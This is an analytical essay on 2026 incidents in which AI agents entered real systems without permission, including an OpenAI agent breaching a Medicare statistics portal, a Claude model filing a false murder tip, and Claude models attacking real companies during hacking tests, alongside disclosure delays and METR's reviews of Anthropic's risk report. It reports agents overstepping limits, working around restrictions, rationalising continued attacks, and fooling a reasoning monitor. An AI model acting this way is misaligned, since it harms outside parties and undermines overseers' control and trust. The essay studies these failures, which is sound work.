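In 2026, AI systems repeatedly got into other people's computers without permission. How the companies and governments involved reacted is more direct evidence of how people respond to AI failures than what happened after Covid-19 or Chernobyl.

The evidence is thin, though. None of the incidents comes near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth claim. If each had cost $10 million to investigate and repair, surely an overestimate for most, it would take 100,000 of them to reach that total. The main cases also happened while developers were training or testing their systems, or using them internally, so they provide little evidence about products that customers use.

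Most of these incidents are also public only because the developer chose to disclose them. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company then said that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds will therefore look worse than one that does neither.

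### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case began early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the Australian government tabled in parliament in November, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

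Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, said the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics and included no personal records. He called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later by emailing an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently didn't know about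 the breach for more than half of that time, and for most of the remainder it knew but the government didn't.

During a test of their hacking ability in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it found the Medicare breach while checking older records after that attack. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, published a notice about Hugging Face and the risks of increasingly capable agents. An OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system 35 days earlier, but the agency did not hear about it until September.

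In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled the response. It also promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. The government set up a separate taskforce to establish whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether existing laws suit AI agents, and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. Information Age says the incident has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

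### The false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Most of the cases were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

One incident involved the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of those pages was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days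 later. They then found that the site had recorded the tip as spam and that it had never gone to investigators.

Nobody seems to have lost anything, but that was because of ordinary spam handling, not a safeguard against AI. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, who would have had no reason to suspect that an AI wrote it.

Anthropic's response went beyond this one site. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

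### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic had already disclosed worse incidents on 30 July. It had been testing its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet, and some models attacked real systems.

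In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic later reran this case from various points, and because the model usually kept attacking, said the good outcome may have been luck.

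Anthropic found these three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator that Anthropic had agreed to let investigate. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result is fairly reassuring about the number of serious break-ins in its records, but staff found the fourth only because an outsider had asked to see the files.

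| Incident | Date | Developer found it | People affected heard from developer | Gap between event and notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October | 81 days |
| Earliest test break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | August or early September | About seven months |

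These delays matter more if AI is improving quickly. A capability that triples every year grows by about 28 percent in 83 days, so at that rate a three-month delay is mostly a discourtesy. At a hundred-thousandfold a year, the fastest rate considered above, the capability grows about fourteenfold in the same period, and the developer would be reporting the conduct of a system much weaker than its latest one.

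These gaps may also be shorter than they would be with a system that was trying to gain power. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide what it had done and never pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise. The developers also had complete records of what their models did, because the models ran on computers the developers controlled or could monitor. They would have no such records for a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

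### How the explanations changed

On 30 July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation a few weeks later. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer clues that the target was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

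In the meantime, Anthropic had written to Congress about the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the letter blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back that explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. A legislator who read only the letter would have thought that fixing the network configuration would solve the problem.

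Still, the developer made the correction itself, publicly and within weeks. Carlsmith worried that developers would fix a symptom and think they had solved the underlying problem, but this developer kept investigating after first blaming the setup, and then reported something more worrying about its own product.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is much better but still poor. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30 percent means for the real world.

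Monitoring has also had mixed results. Anthropic's newer tools for blocking actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Kraus's proposal to have cheap models read a stronger model's records has the same weakness. Monitoring what a system does seems safer than relying on its explanation.

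### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of how dangerous its current models are. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across the board, and that if they did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low". The same report disclosed that one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that nobody there had noticed.

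In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from the July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

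How long a low risk lasts depends on what keeps it low. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards would miss it. The risk is 0.06 percent. If the model's successor has an 80 percent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.4 percent, forty times higher. Developers are working hard to make models more capable, so a low risk that depends on limited capability won't last unless the chances of misalignment and safeguard failure fall.

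Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the section on AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR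 was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them.

That arrangement is better than having no outsider look, and companies with competitors will probably always want to redact something. But an early warning leads to correction only if it persuades people who can act on it, including governments and rival companies, and they are harder to persuade with evidence they can't see.

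### Aschenbrenner's prediction and Soares's

Aschenbrenner predicted that society would be risk-averse, and Soares predicted that it would waste its warnings. Both predictions were about much bigger disasters, so the 2026 cases test them only indirectly.

Some of what happened fits Aschenbrenner's picture quite well. After an agent took some aggregated statistics, a national government responded with a taskforce, a rapid review and plans for a law. A web form marked as spam led to a news story in Philadelphia that warranted an apology, and was included in a report sent to the White House. Anthropic gave up live internet access in its own evaluations, even though the access was useful and it considered the harm small. If institutions react like this to almost no damage, they might react very strongly to a billion dollars of damage.

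But neither company's reported remedies included withdrawing a model. Anthropic listed better monitoring, isolated test environments, rules for outside testers and more alignment training. These measures are sensible, and the company believes the break-ins wouldn't have happened if it had isolated the tests properly. They address how the failure happened, but the companies' responses did little about two other causes on Carlsmith's list, the incentives to press ahead and the number of actors able to take the risk. Anthropic did say the incidents are one reason it supports a coordinated slowing of frontier development, but a slowdown would require its competitors to agree.

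Benton's view in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) is closer to Soares's. Benton, who left Anthropic in late August to join METR, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which he says involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, partly through luck. Nolan notes that the events on the German wiki closely paralleled that attack. OpenAI seems to have missed a chance to learn from the first of these two similar episodes within a year, although it isn't clear whether its management knew about the first before the second happened.

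The Australian government reacted most visibly, but it reacted late, through little fault of its own. Services Australia didn't detect the breach, and by the time it was told, there was nothing left to stop. A government can be as cautious as Aschenbrenner hopes and still depend on a private company to decide when to notify it. Vaccine regulators get reports of side effects, but according to OpenAI, AI developers in 2026 had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by their systems.

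A compulsory reporting deadline would be good evidence for Aschenbrenner's view, especially if Australia's 2027 legislation contained one and companies met it. It would be stronger evidence if a company or government withdrew a profitable model for months because of what it had done, while rivals kept selling theirs. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access is a small version of that test. The caution will have proved real if the suspension is still in force a year later or has been replaced by something demonstrably safer.

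Soares's view would gain support if the suspension ended once news coverage faded, if the Australian law was weakened or never passed, if the same kinds of break-in continued as the models became more capable, or if outsiders kept learning about serious cases from journalists.

The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to detection and response. It could fall because models behave better, because developers have stopped looking, or because models have become better at avoiding notice. The delay between an incident and its discovery is more useful, since a developer that finds problems in two days instead of two months has improved at detection. But like the number of reports, it covers only the incidents that somebody eventually found.
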